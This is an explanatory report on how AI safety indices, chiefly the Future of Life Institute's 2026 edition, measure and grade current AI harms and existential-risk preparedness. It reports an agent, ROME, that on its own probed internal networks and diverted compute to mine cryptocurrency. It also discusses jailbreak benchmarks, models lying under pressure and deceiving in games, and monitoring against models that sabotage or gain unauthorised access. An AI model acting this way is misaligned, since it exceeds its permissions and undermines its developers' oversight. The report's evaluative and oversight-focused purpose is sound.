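# Current AI Harms and Existential Risk in Safety Indices: How the Two Are Measured, Combined and Weighed

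## What a safety index is and what it has to weigh

An AI safety index is a published rating that combines many pieces of evidence about AI companies or their models into grades that readers can compare. The compilers have no power to inspect companies, so they rely on company publications, outside tests of the products, journalism, and whatever companies agree to tell them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the latest edition of one such index, gives each of nine companies an overall grade. Some of the evidence behind those grades concerns harm that AI products may already have done to people, such as lawsuits over users' suicides. Other evidence concerns plans for keeping control of systems more capable than any that exist today, which might do far worse harm or none at all.

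### How an index arrives at a grade

To produce a safety index, its compilers choose indicators, gather evidence on them, have someone grade the evidence, combine the grades and publish the result. An indicator is one item of evidence, such as a company's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) or the existence of a whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute included an indicator in the first edition of its index, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), only if academics and policymakers widely recognised it as part of safe or responsible conduct and the available evidence showed a meaningful difference between companies.

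The second condition excludes any practice that every company keeps secret, however much it matters, because the compilers cannot compare companies on it. For example, the Future of Life Institute says in the 2026 edition that companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, so reviewers look instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. The institute also admits that it cannot check individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

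The evidence for the 2026 edition came from technical documentation, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey of the companies. The compilers sorted it into domains, which are groups of indicators that each receive one grade. Reviewers then gave each company a letter from A+ to F in each domain they graded, using an absolute standard rather than comparing the companies with each other. They decided for themselves how much weight each indicator carried in the grade. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get the overall grade.

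### Current harm, catastrophic risk, existential risk

A current harm is damage that AI systems are already doing to people or institutions. Reviewers for the 2026 edition cited reports that people had used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make fake nude images of others, including minors.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale damage, such as mass deaths, whether or not humanity recovers. A model that helped a small group make and release a deadly pathogen could cause such damage. Existential risk covers only the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors rebuilt. If AI systems permanently escaped human control and people could no longer decide anything important about their own future, that would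 be existential even if nobody died.

Current harm is damage that has already happened, while catastrophic and existential risk are chances of future damage, so grading them takes different evidence. Compilers can collect evidence of lawsuits, leaked records and failed safety tests. Human extinction has no past cases to examine, so reviewers have to judge how well a company is preparing. In the Future of Life Institute's index, the Current Harms domain covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes", while the Existential Safety domain covers preparedness for extreme risks from future systems. The index does not grade catastrophic and existential risk separately; under one indicator, reviewers judge a company's strategy against both.

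### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor names

People who write about AI have often called current harms "near-term" issues and existential risk a "long-term" one. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that these labels conflate several questions, sometimes even within one set of definitions. For example, one guide to AI policy careers defined near-term issues by date, as those society is dealing with today, but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced, so an issue can easily fit both definitions or neither.

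In place of the two labels they proposed four dimensions:

- **Capabilities:** how advanced the AI system is.
- **Impacts:** when the effects on society fall, from immediately to far in the future.
- **Certainty:** how well people understand the problem, and how speculative it is.
- **Extremity:** how large the effects are.

Each is a spectrum, and they are not fully independent, since anyone who studies the most extreme effects will probably have to accept more speculative questions. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that this tension between working on what is extreme and working on what is certain was a central cause of the split between the two research communities.

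The old labels had already led people to misunderstand each other's arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and treated it as evidence against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that such AI could threaten humanity's existence. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone read the dispute between Etzioni and Bostrom as mainly about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now, and less about when superhuman AI would arrive.

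Three cases show how much a case's placement can differ from one dimension to another. The placements are rough, and people who know the cases well could reasonably change some of them.

| Case | How advanced the AI is | When the effects fall | How certain they are | How extreme they are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool that marks down applicants from one group | In use today | At once for the applicant, possibly over decades for the group | Researchers understand the general problem fairly well | Modest in one decision, large across many employers |
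| A chatbot linked to a suicide | In use today | Soon after use | The death is certain, the chatbot's part in it disputed | Total for one person, limited for society as a whole |
| Loss of control of a future system | More advanced than today's, by a disputed margin | Disputed: within a year or so, much later, or never | Speculative | Up to human extinction |

The hiring tool is the clearest "near-term" case when judged by its capabilities, but its impacts may be long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked how the injustices of current algorithmic systems could have very long-lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality, and worried that researchers were neglecting the question because it fitted neither label. A person rejected by several employers' software may earn less for years, and the loss can pass to their children. Whether this happens on a large scale is an empirical question,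 but a grader who counts only the immediate unfairness would miss it if it did.

Even when a current harm has certainly happened, a company's responsibility for it can be uncertain, and a safety grade depends on that responsibility. In the chatbot case, Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI after his suicide, alleging that the company had removed safeguards from ChatGPT over time. His death is not in doubt, but the parties dispute how far the product contributed to it. OpenAI and Google now both face similar claims.

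The label "long-term" no longer suits loss of control, because informed people place the danger anywhere between next year and never. The worry is that companies will use AI systems to build better AI systems, each generation faster than the last, until people can no longer correct or stop them. Several of the 2026 reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards this. In his November 2026 newsletter *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that AIs capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also might not. That is one commentator's judgement, and a system that could overthrow a government need not do so. Loss of control differs from the harms of the hiring tool and the chatbot in being much less certain and much more extreme.

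### The Future of Life Institute's index

According to *AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024), the press release for the first edition, the Future of Life Institute has worked since its founding in 2014 to steer transformative technologies away from extreme large-scale risks. The institute has nonetheless included a separate domain for current harms in every edition, and the two indicators it added in 2026, on safety incidents and military use, are both in that domain.

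Its stated aim is to change what companies do. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is the institute's president, told IEEE Spectrum, in *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety* (2024), that the purpose was to give companies incentives to improve, not to shame anybody. He hoped that executives would look at their grades as universities look at the U.S. News rankings. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who graded the first edition, said in Hardin's release that such an index could encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches. The pressure on companies is entirely reputational. If that pressure works at all, the compilers' choice of indicators determines which improvements it encourages.

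There is a little evidence that companies pay attention. In 2024 only xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) engaged with the survey's specific questions; Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to support the project. In 2026 five of the nine companies responded, including OpenAI. This is weak evidence of any effect on safety, because the survey had shrunk from 85 questions to 35, answering a questionnaire takes little effort, and xAI stopped answering.

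The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index, and the July edition was still the latest as of early December 2026. The scores below for the two middle editions come from its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). All the scores use the US grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Edition | Companies | Highest overall grade | Lowest overall grade |
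|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | Anthropic, C (2.13) | Meta, F (0.65) |
| July 2025 | 7 | Anthropic, C+ (2.64) | DeepSeek, F (0.37) |
| December 2025 | 8 | Anthropic, C+ (2.67) | Alibaba Cloud, D- (0.98) |
| July 2026 | 9 | Anthropic, C+ (2.66) | Mistral, F (0.33) |

Small changes between editions are not very reliable, because the indicators changed (42 in the first edition, 35 in December 2025, 37 in July 2026) and so did some of the reviewers. Letter grades can also be inconsistent within an edition. The 2026 scorecard gives OpenAI a C, the grade Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), but the results text of the same edition gives it a C+ for the same score of 2.28.

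The nine companies in the 2026 edition are Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute chose them mainly for the capability of their models and their continued investment in new ones. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The grades cover only what companies did up to 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. The 37 indicators fall into six domains.

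| Domain | Indicators | What the reviewers grade |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests on current models, including dangerous-capability evaluations (tests of whether a model could do something that would enable severe harm), and outside checks on those tests |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmark results, safeguards, user privacy, the record on incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The company's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk |
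| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy, internal controls and research for systems that could match or exceed human capabilities |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and the protection of whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about models, incidents and extreme risks, and conduct towards lawmakers |

Seven outside experts selected by the institute did the grading. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of Montreal, Sharon Li of Wisconsin-Madison and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing are AI researchers. Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal leads a laboratory on ecological risk and responsible AI, Robert Trager of Oxford studies international governance, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI regulation. The panel includes people who have worked for years on each concern, Krueger on human extinction and Revanur on algorithmic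 bias. For the first edition, the institute picked one subset of reviewers to grade Current Harms and another for existential strategy. In 2026 it again assigned domains by expertise, but it keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the same people judged both.

Anthropic's overall grade of C+ in July 2026 included a B- for Current Harms, the best of the nine companies, and a D+ for Existential Safety. The journalist Nihal Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, pointed out that the top-ranked company was facing questions about whether its technology had helped target a girls' school in Minab, Iran, where a missile strike killed around 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the system had been used. Because the index puts both kinds of harm into one grade, a parent deciding whether to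 let a child talk to the company's chatbot sees the same C+ as a minister worried about losing control of its next model.

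## How current harms are measured

That parent would learn more from Anthropic's Current Harms grade than from its overall grade. But the domain grade also combines nine quite different indicators. Four are benchmark results. Three concern protections a company can choose to adopt: whether outsiders can strip out a model's safeguards, whether its output carries a watermark, and how the company treats users' data. The last two, which the Future of Life Institute introduced in 2026, are a record of reported incidents and an account of each company's work for armed forces.

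Of the harms people usually name first, only privacy has an indicator to itself. Bias and misinformation appear as parts of other indicators.

| Indicator | What the institute records for each company | Where bias, misinformation and privacy come in |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Scores on five safety tests of its main model | One test is on social bias; another includes requests for misinformation |
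| AIR-Bench | Share of improper requests the model refuses | Requests that would violate someone's privacy or defame them |
| TrustLLM | Scores for six qualities of the model | Fairness, truthfulness and privacy each have a score |
| Center for AI Safety benchmarks | Six tests of misuse, honesty and harmful conduct | Lying under pressure, misplaced confidence |
| Safeguards against fine-tuning | Whether outsiders can retrain the model to remove its protections | Not directly |
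| Watermarking | Whether text and images carry a mark that AI made them | Misinformation |
| User privacy | Whether the company trains on users' conversations by default, and whether users can run a model privately | Privacy |
| Major incidents | Publicly reported incidents and the company's response | Leaked chats, fake sexual images |
| Military use | Defence contracts, policies and limits | Surveillance |

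### What the benchmarks test

HELM Safety is a set of five tests from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). According to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), the center picked each test to cover a different kind of risk:

- **SimpleSafetyTests** consists of requests that almost anyone would call harmful. CRFM treats it as a lower bound.
- **HarmBench** has 400 harmful requests, on subjects from cybercrime to chemical weapons.
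- **AnthropicRedTeam** uses prompts from people and models who were trying to provoke harmful behaviour.
- **XSTest** mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, so a model loses points for refusing too much as well as for refusing too little, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* explains.
- **BBQ** is a multiple-choice test of social bias.

Two AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, judge the replies on every test except BBQ, where the reply must match the correct option exactly. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The Future of Life Institute retrieved these results on 31 May 2026.

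| Company and model | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | BBQ | Listed average | Current Harms grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3.6 Max | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.98 | C- |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | C |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.96 | B- |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.87 | C |
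| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.87 | F |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.81 | C- |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.80 | D- |
| Mistral, Large 3 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.67 | F |

Meta is missing because its Muse Spark model had no results on any of the four benchmarks. Reviewers gave Meta a D- based only on the other five indicators.

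The institute describes the HarmBench column as a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards. The original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to its requests, but according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, the HELM version puts each request to the model directly. A score of 0.99 therefore means that a model nearly always refuses direct requests, but it is weak evidence of how the model responds to jailbreaks.

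AIR-Bench is similar but larger. It tests models with 5,694 prompts covering 314 categories of risk drawn from government regulations and company policies. Every prompt violates those rules and models score by refusing, so a model that refused everything would get full marks. Z.ai's model has the highest score of the eight on AIR-Bench (0.94) and the lowest on XSTest (0.46), as one would expect if it also refuses harmless requests. But it also did worst on SimpleSafetyTests, where refusing is always right, so over-refusal can't fully explain its results.

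TrustLLM combines more than 30 datasets on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. Total scores differ little between most companies. Seven of the eight tested models score between 0.57 and 0.62, and Mistral's scores 0.50. Most models score lowest on fairness, and none scores above 0.43 on it.

The companies' scores differ more on the benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose dashboard is itself a rating. The six tests measure whether a model follows malicious instructions while acting as an agent, refuses dangerous questions about virology, expresses less confidence when it is likely to be wrong, lies under pressure, deceives others in text-based games, and causes needless harm in text adventures. Lower scores are better. Anthropic has the best average (34.8), followed by OpenAI (42.3), and Mistral has the worst (69.3).

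The virology test would fit at least as well in a domain on catastrophic risk, since the worry is that a model will help somebody make a pathogen. A model that refuses plain requests for help with a crime may evidently still answer expert questions that could serve one. Alibaba's model scored 0.99 on HarmBench, part of HELM Safety, but 99.5 on the virology test, where lower is better. This appears to mean that it refused almost none of the hazardous questions. The models from Google, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral did about as badly, while Anthropic's scored 42.3 and xAI's 43.9.

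### A zero on the test of social bias

Stanford AIMS Lab's *BBQ* consists of questions about people from different social groups. For example, a model might be told that an old man and a young man booked a taxi by phone, then asked which of them had trouble with it. Each question appears twice, first without the facts needed to answer it and then with them. When the facts are missing, the right choice is that nobody can tell, but a model that relies on stereotypes will pick the old man.

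Gemini 3.1 Pro's listed score on this test is 0.00. Prejudice alone could hardly explain that, because even a model that always picked the stereotype would be right whenever the facts matched it. Random guessing would also score well above zero. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists a score of 0.96 for Google's previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in November 2025.

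Google's five scores average 0.70, but the table lists 0.87, which is the average without its zero on BBQ. The averages of the other seven companies all include BBQ, even Mistral's score of 0.14. The most likely explanation is that Google's zero stands for a missing result or a failed run, and that whoever calculated the average left it out. The institute offers no explanation. In the table for the Center for AI Safety benchmarks, it marks a missing Alibaba result as not available and averages the remaining five scores. Marking Google's BBQ score the same way would have kept readers from mistaking the zero for a measurement.

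The error affects any comparison between Google and xAI. Both have an average of 0.87, but Google's covers four tests and xAI's covers five. On the four tests they have in common, xAI's model is ahead by about 0.06. The AIR-Bench table contains another mistake. It gives Google's average as 0.77, which can't be right because the four category scores beneath it range from 0.81 to 0.85.

Google's zero is one of several odd BBQ results. Between November 2025 and May 2026, xAI's score fell from 0.94 to 0.63 and DeepSeek's from 0.97 to 0.49. Both companies had released new models, but it seems unlikely that these were so much more prejudiced than the old ones. Exact matching may be part of the reason, because a model can lose the point for adding words around the right option. The institute also reports only accuracy on BBQ, although CRFM lists a separate bias score for the same test. A model can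 have low accuracy without being prejudiced if it answers "nobody can tell" too often.

Google's model has the highest fairness score of the eight in TrustLLM, so it ranks first on one measure of bias and last on the other. BBQ has become too easy to be informative for models that handle the format, and AIMS Lab marks it as saturated. Neither measure covers what happens when an employer uses one of these models to screen thousands of job applications.

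### Fine-tuning, watermarks and users' data

The other long-standing indicators rely on company documents rather than model tests. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can remove the model's safeguards. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can keep its filters running, but it loses that control if it publishes the weights, because anyone can download and alter them. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish the weights of their most capable models without any protection against tampering. The other six companies keep theirs private, though all except Anthropic have released the weights of older or smaller models.

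Publishing weights counts in a company's favour under user privacy, because the institute considers whether people can run a powerful model on their own machines. A hospital that runs a model this way need not send patients' records to anyone. Publishing weights can help a company on one indicator and hurt it on another in the same domain, so each reviewer has to decide which matters more.

The rest of the privacy indicator concerns training on users' conversations, which all nine companies do by default. Anthropic used to ask ordinary users for permission first, but since August 2025 it has included their conversations unless they opt out. Alibaba offers no way to opt out. OpenAI, Google and Mistral make exceptions for some business customers. These differences in policy are small. Cases where a company loses control of people's data go under incidents instead.

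Watermarking is the closest the domain comes to an indicator on misinformation. A watermark is a pattern or hidden mark that lets a detector recognise AI output. Google uses one called SynthID in text and images, though only approved journalists, media professionals and researchers can use its text detector. OpenAI has developed a text watermark but not released it, partly because it fears that people could get around it and that it could stigmatise people who write in English as a second language. OpenAI also attaches data about origin to its images, but this data can be removed. The institute found nothing for Anthropic, xAI or Mistral. It credits the three Chinese companies because a national standard requires them to label AI content, which is evidence of a legal duty more than of what their products do.

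None of this measures how much false material the companies' products produce or how many people believe it. The domain is supposed to cover outcomes, but these indicators cover safeguards, such as watermarks, and policies, such as default settings. A company could improve on both without reducing the harm that reaches the public.

### Why equal benchmark scores led to a C and an F

Google and xAI have the same listed averages on three of the four benchmarks: 0.87 on HELM Safety, 0.77 on AIR-Bench and 0.57 on TrustLLM. xAI does better on the fourth, which is from the Center for AI Safety. Yet Google got a C for Current Harms and xAI got an F. In their comments, the reviewers cited what Grok had done in public.

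In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Grok had generated about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on X over 24 hours. Researchers estimated it made about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 depicting children. Three teenagers have brought a class action alleging that people used Grok to turn their photographs into child sexual abuse material. xAI at first blamed its users. It later said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, but the Guardian found that Grok's separate app still allowed this.

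HELM Safety could not have detected any of this harm, because it tests text and the harm came from an image generator. xAI's text scores rose sharply over the same period. Its HarmBench score went from 0.40 in November 2025 to 0.91 in May 2026, and its AIR-Bench score almost doubled from the 0.40 listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025). While xAI's product was causing some of the most widespread harm in the index, anyone who followed only the benchmarks would have concluded that the company was becoming much safer.

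Google's record is also serious, but its responsibility is more disputed. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI, claiming that one of Character.AI's chatbots had encouraged her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She argued that Google was a co-creator because it had supplied money, staff and technology. Google replied that Character.AI was a separate company that designed and managed its own models. Her case and four others were settled in 2026, so no court decided who was right. In another suit, Joel Gavalas alleges that Google's own chatbot, Gemini, drove his 36-year-old son to suicide. Google says that Gemini told the son it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times.

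Placing these records two grade steps apart is a matter of judgement. The grading scale reserves an F for "widespread failures" and uncontrolled serious harms, which describes Grok's images well. Someone who weighs deaths more heavily than the number of victims could reasonably want a lower grade for Google.

Incidents explain Alibaba's C- much less well. Its one entry concerns ROME, an experimental agent that, during training and without any instruction, began probing internal networks and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall detected this, its researchers described it in a paper, and the reviewers gave the company credit for handling it properly. The incident seems to have harmed nobody outside the company. It is also a small example of what the Existential Safety domain covers, since an AI system acted against its developers' wishes. The low grade may owe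 more to the virology result, the lack of a privacy opt-out or US allegations of military ties, which Alibaba denies. Nobody outside the panel can tell without knowing how the reviewers weighted these factors.

Mistral also received an F, but for almost the opposite reasons to xAI. Its model came last on all four benchmarks, while its incident entry describes a crime against the company, the theft of 450 repositories of code and training data.

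### Reading the incident record

The institute includes any publicly reported incident in which a company's AI product caused or could have caused serious harm, and reviewers also consider how the company responded. The facts are much better established for some incidents than for others.

The harms attributed to OpenAI are mostly allegations. Besides the Raine case, a Texas couple allege that ChatGPT told their 19-year-old son he could safely combine two drugs that then killed him. South Korean prosecutors allege that a woman consulted ChatGPT about lethal mixtures before poisoning three men, two of whom died. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation over advice ChatGPT allegedly gave a gunman at Florida State University. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the answers were facts anyone could find online.

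The case of Tumbler Ridge in Canada, where an 18-year-old killed eight people, differs because OpenAI accepts part of what was reported. It had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier and did not tell the police, although a dozen employees had reportedly flagged the conversations as a sign of imminent danger. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised to refer such cases to the police more readily. This may be the most useful entry in the record for judging a company's safety practices, because it shows what OpenAI knew and what it did next.

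Meta's entry includes a jury verdict that may have little to do with AI. A New Mexico jury found that the company had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. One of the index's reviewers cited the verdict, but Meta had asked the judge before the trial to bar any mention of AI chatbots. The state's separate allegation that Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to romantic chatbots is more directly about AI. Meta says the allegation relies on selective quotation.

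Incidents and benchmarks also involve different products. The lawsuits concern chatbots that people used in 2025 or earlier, while the benchmarks test models that were current in May 2026. OpenAI says it has replaced the version in the Texas case and has run new mental-health tests before release since GPT-5.3. The incident record overstates the present product's risk if those changes work, but if they don't, a grade based on benchmarks would understate it until the courts make that clear, which may take years.

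### Military use

The institute added an indicator on military use because companies were moving into decisions about life and death. OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies that November, and Google dropped its pledge not to build weapons in February 2025. By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The indicator covers how far a company supplies armed forces, and its policies, openness and safeguards. The institute reasons that failures in military use can kill people, and that defence contracts can tempt a company to put speed before safety.

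Anthropic's record on this is mixed. In February 2026 it refused a Pentagon demand to allow any lawful use of its models, insisting on two limits: no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never given to an American firm, and Anthropic sued. But the Washington Post had also reported that Anthropic's Claude, as part of a Pentagon targeting system called Maven, may have been involved in the strike on the school in Minab. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this. Amodei said that such a use would not have crossed the company's limits, since a human had made the final decision.

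The reviewers praised Anthropic for its "good hard red lines" and criticised its "questionable military engagements". It still led the domain with a B-. Much of that is explained by its benchmark results, which had the best averages on TrustLLM and the Center for AI Safety tests. Its record also included no lawsuits over users' deaths. The domain has nine indicators and no fixed weights, so a reviewer who thought Anthropic's possible part in the deaths of over a hundred children outweighed everything else could have given it an F. The other reviewers' grades would have softened the effect of that F on the final grade.

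The panel also seems to have applied the indicator unevenly, since it explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. Mistral earns 10 to 15% of its revenue from defence, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said choices about deployment "are not our business". This position is much weaker than Anthropic's, but the panel made no comparable comment about it. The published results describe xAI as committed to military AI "without ideological constraints", but the grading sheet attributes those words to the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth.

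### Comparing grades across editions

The domain had seven indicators in December 2025 and nine in July 2026. OpenAI's grade in it was a B in July 2025, a C- in December 2025 and a C in July 2026. Wrongful-death suits against the company began between July and December 2025, which may explain the drop, but the institute has not published the individual grades that would confirm this.

The rise of a third of a letter grade in 2026 is harder to interpret, and it is too small to show that ChatGPT became safer. OpenAI's average on HELM Safety barely changed between the two later editions (0.98, then 0.97), and its AIR-Bench score stayed at 0.93. The institute had also added an indicator that lists incidents, and OpenAI's list is one of the longest. These changes would lead one to expect a lower grade. Perhaps reviewers gave credit for the company's new safeguards, or perhaps the change in the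 panel raised the grade.

### What the domain leaves out

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the domain "likely understates the true scope of harm". It advises readers to treat benchmark performance as a floor, and one reviewer described passing the tests as no more than "basic functionality". The institute lists harms that benchmarks miss, including psychosis and self-harm associated with AI, loss of independent thinking, effects on education, concentration of power and environmental costs. The new incident indicator captures some of the self-harm cases, but the domain does not cover the other harms.

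There are practical reasons for this. If students learn less because they hand their essays to chatbots, the loss comes from many products, and no grader could divide it among nine companies. Concentration of power is even harder to grade by company, since it may come from the success of the whole industry. Environmental impact should be easier, because electricity and water use can be measured, but a fair comparison would need figures for each company's AI work alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has added human agency and environmental sustainability to its list of responsible AI dimensions, and a fuller index would need to cover both.

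Incident databases are another way to count harms. The AI Incident Database and the AI incidents monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collect reports of harm from any developer's AI systems. These databases can include a biased hiring tool or a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match, neither of which would show up in tests of nine companies' main models. The institute cites the OECD's entry on the theft from Mistral.

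These collections depend heavily on what journalists report. A death that leads to a lawsuit in the United States will probably be included, but a job applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn that there was anything to report. Harm in countries with little press freedom is also likely to go unrecorded, which may be one reason the index has so few incidents for Chinese companies. The number of recorded incidents can rise because AI is doing more damage, more people are using it, or reporters have become more interested in it.

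Even a complete list would need careful counting, because entries differ in scale. In the index's record, xAI and Z.ai have one entry each. xAI's covers about 3 million images, while Z.ai's concerns a Chinese state agency's finding that the company's chatbot had collected more user data than people had authorised. Counting victims would separate the two, but it would also make a company with hundreds of millions of users look worse than an equally careless one with few. Comparing how dangerous the products are would require dividing the harm by the amount of use, and the index gives no figures for use.

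## How preparedness for existential risk is measured

No existential disaster has happened, so reviewers can grade only plans, research and precautions, and nobody can check whether the companies with better grades were safer. In July 2026 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for Existential Safety, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. The Future of Life Institute writes in its summary that no company exceeds a C-, but the highest grade in its table is a D+.

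### What the four indicators record

The strategy indicator measures whether a company has published a detailed plan for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute wants the plan to cover alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend) and control (being able to stop or correct the system if it doesn't). The plan should also set out when the company would halt development and how it would prevent insiders from using a very powerful system to seize political power. The standard is high because several of the companies expect to build such systems within two to five years.

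None of the nine meets it. The institute found no public strategy at any company that explains how it will ensure alignment or control, and no plan that quantifies the chance of failure. The closest is probably a technical report that Google DeepMind's safety team published in April 2025. The team proposed two lines of defence, one inside the model and one consisting of security measures around it. Before deploying a model, the company would write a safety case, a structured argument either that the model cannot do severe harm or that the controls would catch any attempt. But this is a research agenda, and the institute distinguishes between proposals by a company's researchers and strategies that its leaders have declared.

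The indicator on internal monitoring and control covers how companies supervise their own use of new models. Staff are usually the first to let a highly capable model work for long periods, so a model with the wrong aims could sabotage research or gain unauthorised access before the public uses it. General promises to monitor don't count. OpenAI says it already uses an AI model to review the work of internal coding agents and alert the company to suspicious actions. Anthropic promises to log all critical development work and have AI analyse the logs. It also admits that AI systems will do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, which would be a serious weakness if those systems were deceptive.

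To measure technical research, the institute counts publications that could plausibly help avert large-scale risks. It started from a list by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, and extended it to the end of May 2026. A simple count gives a minor paper the same weight as a breakthrough and can't show whether a company uses its own findings.

The last indicator is support for outside researchers through mentoring, money or unusually deep access to models. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The Future of Life Institute lists a Google DeepMind fund that gives out $5 million to $15 million a year. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship and usually offers researchers $1,000 in free use of its models. The Future of Life Institute also treats published weights as a form of deep access,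 so they count in a company's favour here, as they do under user privacy.

The grades for December 2025 in this table come from the Future of Life Institute's summary of that edition.

| Company | Safety publications, 2023 to May 2026 | Monitoring of internal use | Support for outside researchers | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | Promises to log and analyse critical work | Mentors, fellowships, free model use | D | D+ |
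| OpenAI | 28 | Monitoring of coding agents in operation | Mentors, grants, free model use | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | Extra safeguards if it judges the risk unacceptable | Mentors, grants | D | D |
| Meta | 9 | Promises regular risk assessments | Early access for outside evaluators | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | No public plan | Published weights | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0 | No public plan | Published weights, including partly trained versions | F | F |
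| Z.ai | 0 | No public plan, some measures reported in the survey | Published weights | F | F |
| xAI | 0 | No public plan | None found | F | F |
| Mistral | 0 | No public plan | Published weights | Not included | F |

### What separates a D+ from an F

The institute gives an A only for a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards. A B requires a strategy likely to prevent catastrophic risks, and a C requires a basic one with limited measurable safeguards. A D is for vague or incomplete plans with little sign of technical rigour. An F is for companies that have no credible strategy, lack safeguards, or increase exposure to catastrophic risk.

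This scale is mostly about strategy, but according to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy". The three scored above the rest only because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers. Anthropic's D+ therefore doesn't mean that it has a weak plan while Mistral has none. The number of publications doesn't fully explain the order, since Google DeepMind has 12 more than OpenAI but a lower grade.

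The wording of the F could also justify a much lower grade for the leading companies. Several reviewers thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were risking an irreversible loss of control by racing to build AI that improves itself. Anyone who believes that could reasonably say that both companies increase catastrophic risk and deserve an F, however many papers they publish. One could also argue that safety research is most valuable at the companies closest to building dangerous systems. The scale includes no way to weigh a company's safety research against the danger it creates by racing.

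Six companies share an F, so the grade also doesn't show how they differ. Reviewers noted that Meta had begun to engage with these risks, and in 2026 the company added loss of control to the dangers its safety framework covers. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

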